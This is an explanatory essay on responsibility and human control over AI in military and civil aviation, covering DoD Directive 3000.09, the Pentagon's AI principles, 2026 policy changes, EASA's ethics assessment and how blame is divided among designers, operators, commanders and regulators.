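| Principle | What it requires | Example |
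|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Staff use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | A commander cannot blame the network for a flight the commander ordered |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | A camera that checks landing sites for people recognises wheelchair users as well as it recognises people on foot |
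| Traceable | The relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data and design | Investigators can find out which version flew and what data trained it |
| Reliable | AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers those uses throughout its life | Tests in clear air do not justify flights in icing |
| Governable | AI does its intended job and can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves | A safety pilot can disconnect the controller |

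The table in Hobbs and Li's primer repeats the wording for "reliable" under "governable", evidently by mistake. Anyone who relies on the table will miss the only principle about switching a system off.

Most of these duties fall on people rather than the machine, so the principles are closer to Hobbs and Li's view than to Pflanzer's. But the principles rely on terms such as "appropriate" and "deliberate", which engineers cannot measure. The Pentagon tacitly concedes this in the directive, which requires two of its offices to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for applying the principles.

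### Human judgment over the use of force

Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could exercise that judgement beforehand, by deciding where, when and against what the weapon may act, so a person need not approve every shot. The weapon must keep to those limits, and if it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. Trained operators must also be able to understand the weapon's controls, see its status and turn its functions on and off.

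An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent.

The directive doesn't say what level of judgement is appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the ambiguous wording when it reissued the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. Shooting down a missile seconds before impact does call for a different procedure from attacking a convoy, but without a definition, it is hard to show after an unlawful attack that anyone exercised too little judgement.

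### Authority to fly and authority to fire

The directive does not apply to unarmed aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the AI does. Whether it applies to armed aircraft depends mainly on whether a person or the AI selects the target.

| What the AI does | Category in the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Flies an unarmed jet from take-off to landing | Outside the directive | No |
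| Flies an armed jet and fires at a particular enemy aircraft that an operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Selects and shoots down missiles attacking a crewed aircraft, while an operator supervises | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, under an exemption for local defence |
| Selects and attacks enemy aircraft by itself | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

A semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets, rank them and decide when to fire, as long as an operator chooses which target or specific group to attack. The AI in Sweden's Gripen tests did less than this, only signalling to the pilot when to fire.

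An AI that flies the aircraft can also affect the pilot's decision to fire. Suppose the AI reaches a firing position in 20 seconds, but the pilot needs 30 seconds to confirm what the target is. The pilot still has the authority to fire, but must either decide before confirming the target or lose the shot. Designers could avoid this by making the AI wait until the pilot has confirmed the target.

An operator may select a group as a target, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but groups can break up. Just Security gives the example of a tank formation that scatters before a drone swarm arrives. If the swarm then looks for individual tanks, it may be selecting targets itself. If the swarm attacks unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

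Software outside the aircraft may also select the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. A pilot who picks from another AI's list is formally selecting the target. But in the Hanover experiment, most pilots who received recommendations accepted a bad one without considering traffic, so a formal choice may involve little independent judgement.

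### What changed in 2025 and 2026?

The directive's text did not change in 2025, but the policy around it began to shift in 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. In April, the military revised its targeting doctrine, which, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That assurance is stricter than the directive, but it is easier to abandon because it is not a written rule.

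On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version. The memorandum neither mentions nor repeals the five principles. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to the "governable" principle. Departments must align their policies with the memorandum, so the principles could change along with the directive.

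Written principles also don't guarantee that engineers will follow them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about six "responsible AI" tenets based on earlier ethical principles. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. The Pentagon office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage.

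Congress may make the rules more specific. Liang reports that a Senate committee's version of the annual defence bill would write the requirement for human judgement into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and collect reports of failures and near misses. Those records would make it much easier to find out who was responsible. The House version left more to the Pentagon, and Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* indicated in November that negotiators were still working on the final bill.

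### Pilots as parents

Pilots may feel responsible for an AI even when they have little control over it. For *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming* (2023), Lopez, Textor and colleagues interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots, who saw themselves as parents of a machine teammate that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour and might still trust it after an unethical act. Once they considered it mature, they would probably lose trust in it after the same act. To trust it again, they would want to understand how it had reached its decision and see signs that it was improving, but they doubted they could understand a machine's processing.

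The interviews asked a small group about teammates that mostly did not exist yet, so they show how some pilots think about responsibility, not how pilots in general would act. The comparison with parents is also flawed, because pilots do not train the network themselves, and the people who do may replace it with the next software update. A pilot who excuses a dangerous manoeuvre as immaturity might not report it to the engineers, the only people who can correct it.

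### EASA's questions for designers

In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks civil designers for an ethics-based assessment in addition to the usual safety and security assessments. For this, EASA adapts a European Union checklist for trustworthy AI, with questions in seven areas: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

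For a learned flight controller, the questions on oversight and robustness largely repeat the safety work. Other questions could reveal problems that a safety assessment would miss. A controller that finds a more efficient approach path might save fuel but move the noise to a poorer district. A system that listens for stress in a pilot's voice collects personal data, which an employer might want to use for other purposes. The assessment suits Hobbs and Li's approach because it examines the designers' choices rather than whether the network is moral. The assessment's value depends largely on how critically EASA reads the answers, because the company seeking approval writes them.

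In EASA's 2024–25 survey on AI ethics, about 230 aviation professionals rated how acceptable they found eight hypothetical uses of AI. Their ratings averaged 4.4 on a seven-point scale, just above the midpoint of 4, and about two-thirds of them rejected at least one use. People with strong opinions are more likely to answer such a survey, so the average may not represent the profession. The rejections are still useful to designers because they suggest that professionals judge each use separately rather than AI as a whole.

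### Can a pilot be blamed for what they could not stop?

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed for something only if they knew what was happening, or were in a position to know, and had some control over it. It would therefore be unfair to blame a pilot for failing to intervene if the pilot had no way to understand what a learned controller was doing, or had only 0.8 seconds to stop an unwanted descent, as in the earlier example at 150 metres.

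The same pilot may still deserve blame for an earlier decision. Suppose the manual forbids using the controller in icing, and the pilot switches it on in icing anyway. The pilot may be helpless once the descent begins, but engaged the controller knowingly and freely. The pilot deserves this blame only if the manual was clear and the pilot had been trained on it.

Blame often falls on whoever was closest to the controls. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame when a complex system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. After the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver deserved some of the blame for not watching the road, but investigators had also faulted Uber's inadequate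 precautions against driver complacency.

In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a US criminal charge over the 737 MAX. The only individual to stand trial, a former chief technical pilot, was acquitted. Prosecutors can therefore hold a company responsible even when they cannot prove that any one employee committed a crime.

Learned controllers also raise the concern that the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the "responsibility gap" in 2004. If a controller issues a fatal command that its designers could not predict and the pilot could not stop, apparently nobody is to blame. For aircraft, the gap is narrower than it looks, because someone approved the flight knowing that the controller was not fully predictable. In US military programmes, a named official accepts that risk in writing. If the official had honest information and made a reasonable decision, perhaps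 nobody deserves blame for the crash. Someone must still compensate the victims and correct the fault, and both duties can be assigned before the first flight.

### Dividing the responsibility

A person's responsibility does not shrink because other people are also responsible. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft with a learned controller flies into icing, which the controller was never trained to handle, and crashes into a house. Several people may each be fully responsible for a different mistake.

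The designers are responsible for stating the controller's limits, testing it within them and warning the operator when the aircraft is about to exceed them. They are also responsible for confusing displays. Directive 3000.09 lists faulty interaction between people and machines as a possible cause of a weapon's failure, alongside coding errors. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 2026, the Pentagon has held development teams fully accountable for code that AI generates. A person must also approve any change the AI makes to safety-critical functions.

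The operator, whether an airline, a military unit or a remote pilot, is responsible for using the aircraft as intended, including checking the forecast for ice. Hobbs and Li divide duties between designers and operators similarly. If the operator's staff had no training on the controller's limits, whoever put them on duty is mostly at fault.

A commander who ordered the flight despite the forecast is responsible for that order, even if someone else pressed the button. The directive requires commanders to use autonomous weapons in keeping with their design, testing and operator training, though it would not cover this aircraft if it was unarmed. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, point out that the June 2026 memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. This makes clear who is accountable, but it also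 means the military largely judges its own conduct.

Regulators are responsible for the evidence they accept. If an authority approved the aircraft on the assumption that a remote pilot would notice ice within two seconds, it should have asked for proof. But regulators' legal exposure may be small. EASA disclaims any liability for the accuracy and completeness of its guidance, which leaves the applicant to ensure that the design is safe.

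Designers' responsibility for how their system is used also depends on how much say they have in that use. Liang reports that in February and March 2026, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A supplier that must accept any lawful use is less responsible for the missions its customer chooses, and commanders are correspondingly more responsible. The supplier must still disclose where its system fails, because a commander who was never told about the icing limit cannot fairly be blamed for ignoring it.
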